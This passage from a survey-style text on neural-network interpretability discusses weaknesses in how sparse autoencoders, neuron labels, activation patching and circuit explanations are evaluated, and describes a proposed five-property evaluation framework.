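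Their best evidence against a standard measure comes from probing, which tests how well a single latent can detect a concept such as positive sentiment. In one setting, an autoencoder with fixed random directions reached 70% accuracy, the same as a fully trained one, and an autoencoder with fixed activation weights reached 65%. The test picks the best of the autoencoder's 73,728 latents for each concept, so at least one is likely to match the concept by chance.

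Korznikov and colleagues also built a benchmark with a known answer, much as Yang and Kim had done for saliency maps. They trained four types of autoencoder on artificial activations, each the sum of, on average, 20 of 3,200 known directions. When every direction was equally common, three of the four explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions (3 of the 3,200 in one case). The fourth, TopK, recovered 99.9%. When some directions were much rarer than others, as is probably true in language, TopK recovered 43% and the others 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features, and recovery depends heavily on the type of autoencoder. Korznikov and colleagues call their results a critique of evaluation and not a verdict on autoencoders, much as Adebayo and colleagues had said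 of their own tests.

### Neurons, labels and illusions

Doubts about looking inside the network are older than sparse autoencoders. Leavitt and Morcos treated saliency maps and the study of single neurons as two cases of the same mistake, in which researchers trust a picture or a label because it makes sense to them. They illustrated the risk with Ferenc Huszár's thought experiment about a neuron that responds to images of random static. A program that searches for the neuron's ideal input may produce a plain grey square, which looks nothing like the images that normally activate it. In *Don't Trust Your Eyes* (2023), Geirhos and colleagues likewise warned that such generated images can be an unreliable guide to what a network does.

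A correctly labelled neuron may still have little effect on the network's behaviour. One well-known neuron in a text model tracked whether a review was positive or negative, but Leavitt and Morcos report that removing it barely affected the model's ability to judge sentiment. In image classifiers, neurons that respond mostly to one class were no more important than others in some experiments, but slightly more important in an experiment that removed several neurons at once. In language models, there is evidence that removing neurons selective for linguistic features does more damage than removing less selective ones.

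Removing a neuron is also a limited test, because the network learned its other weights with that neuron in place. In separate work, Leavitt and Morcos therefore trained image classifiers with a penalty on neurons that favour one class. The networks did about as well without such neurons, and sometimes better. A network therefore doesn't need them, though an ordinary network may still use the ones it has. Leavitt and Morcos recommend making predictions that could fail. For example, if curve detectors matter, removing them should hurt accuracy on round objects in proportion to the detectors' selectivity. The head and curve-detector experiments in the circuits work had already come close to this standard.

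Testing a neuron's label on the same data used to choose it may not reveal that the label is too narrow. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) found that the sentences that most strongly activate a neuron can suggest one simple concept in one collection of text and a different one in another. A researcher with a single collection could name the neuron with confidence, remove it, see the expected effect on that text, and still be wrong about what it does elsewhere. Nanda raises a similar concern about patching. Researchers studied the "John and Mary" circuit only on sentences of that form, and its heads could be doing something entirely different in other text.

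Interventions can also create an illusion. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2024), Makelov, Lange and Nanda described how this can happen when researchers patch a direction instead of a whole activation. Take a layer with two activations, $(a,b)$. The first records which name came up twice, as 1 or −1, but nothing downstream reads it. The second determines the output but is 0 on every normal prompt. Now patch only the part of the activations that lies along the direction $(1,1)$, from a prompt with $(1,0)$ into one with $(-1,0)$:

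$$(-1,0)+\frac{(2,0)\cdot(1,1)}{2}\,(1,1)=(-1,0)+(1,1)=(0,1)$$

The second activation is now 1, so the output changes. The patch has switched on a normally dormant path, much as deleting pixels can trigger a response unrelated to the missing information. The name never reaches the output by this route, although the result makes the direction seem to carry it. Copying both activations in full reveals the problem in this case, because it gives $(1,0)$ and leaves the output unchanged, which shouldn't happen if part of what was copied controls the answer.

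More experiments don't always settle which explanation is right, because several may pass all of them. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux et al., 2025) showed that small networks can contain more than one circuit that reproduces their behaviour, and that one circuit can fit more than one account of what it computes. Suppose two units both copy the input, and the output switches on if either of them is on. Each unit on its own is a circuit that reproduces the behaviour. Similarly, a unit's activation might be high only when both of its inputs are high. The unit computes "and" if high stands for "true", but "or" if high stands for "false", since the output is then false only when both inputs are false. Both accounts predict the same result for every intervention on the unit. Someone who knows how the surrounding network uses "high" might be able to choose between them, but that requires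 interpreting the surrounding network too.

This resembles the dispute over $\min(x_1,x_2)$, where knowing the function completely did not settle how important each input was. In that dispute the two methods gave different numbers for the same thing, whereas these two accounts agree on everything the unit does and differ only in what they call it. This difference matters less to a researcher who wants to predict the model's behaviour than to one who wants to know what it is "thinking".

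Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that mechanistic researchers still present attention patterns as if they were saliency maps, although they check them with causal experiments more often than earlier researchers did. They add that linear probes and sparse autoencoders are open to old criticisms of probing, including a lack of causal evidence. A latent can be active on every mention of a city without affecting what the model writes about that city. Intervening on the latent can reveal this, but researchers have to repeat the test for each of thousands of latents.

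### Simple baselines and common standards

An explanation can pass causal tests and still be less useful than a simpler method. *AxBench* (Wu et al., 2025) compared ways to detect a concept inside a language model and to steer the model's writing towards it. Prompting steered the model better than any method that altered its activations. For detection, simply comparing average activations with and without the concept was among the best methods. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either task.

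This is a fair test of whether autoencoders are the best tool for concepts a researcher can already name. It is much weaker evidence about their value for finding concepts nobody has thought of, because the simpler methods require a researcher to specify the concept in advance. TCAV was also given the concept in advance in Adebayo and colleagues' study of unknown cues.

Barez and colleagues, whose survey covers methods up to mid-2026, consider evaluation one of the field's most pressing problems. The group includes Hooker, who built the ROAR benchmark, and Saphra. They complain that papers report hand-picked examples, leave out simple baselines and reward explanations that are persuasive rather than faithful, all of which critics had said about saliency maps. They propose to judge every method on five properties, most of which have a close counterpart in the older tests:

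| Property | How to measure it | Counterpart for saliency maps |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Compare a component's score with the effect of changing it | Comparing a map with an occlusion map |
| Completeness | Find how much of the behaviour the identified parts account for | Scores that add up to the change in output |
| Stability | Repeat with new random seeds, settings and paraphrased prompts | Shifted and slightly altered images |
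| Causal validity | Disable the identified parts, then everything else | Removing the top-ranked pixels, or keeping only those |
| Human interpretability | See whether people predict the model better with the explanation | Prediction tasks with and without maps |

For causal validity, Barez and colleagues recommend comparing a circuit with random sets of components of the same size. Song and colleagues' random rectangles served the same purpose for ROAR. Barez and colleagues also suggest other baselines, including random directions and individual neurons, but not an untrained model, although they cite Heap and colleagues elsewhere in the survey. An untrained model would be a sensible addition because it tests whether the method's findings depend on anything the model learned, which is a different question from whether the method found the right features, the one that random directions in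 a trained model test.

Few circuits would do well on all five properties. Barez and colleagues write that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at the same time, and typically explains 60% to 80% of the variation in a behaviour. The rest may come from backup components or from rare cases that the circuit doesn't handle. They admit that their thresholds for success are somewhat arbitrary and that a full evaluation may take too much compute for large models. Researchers may therefore keep reporting the two or three measures that are easiest to compute. For autoencoders, these have included the ones that random baselines can match.

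In their survey, Barez and colleagues say that input attribution, including saliency maps, can help with triage, debugging and a first audit, but is not enough when safety depends on explaining the model's internal computation. They cite the failures under randomized weights and shifted inputs as reasons for caution. Of the three uses, debugging has the best support, since maps revealed classifiers that relied on snow, bamboo or sky. A first audit is harder to justify if the aim is to find unsuspected problems, since the maps gave no clear warning of unknown cues. Barez and colleagues would use mechanistic methods to find such hidden faults, though they also say that the link between understanding a model and making it safer remains largely untested.
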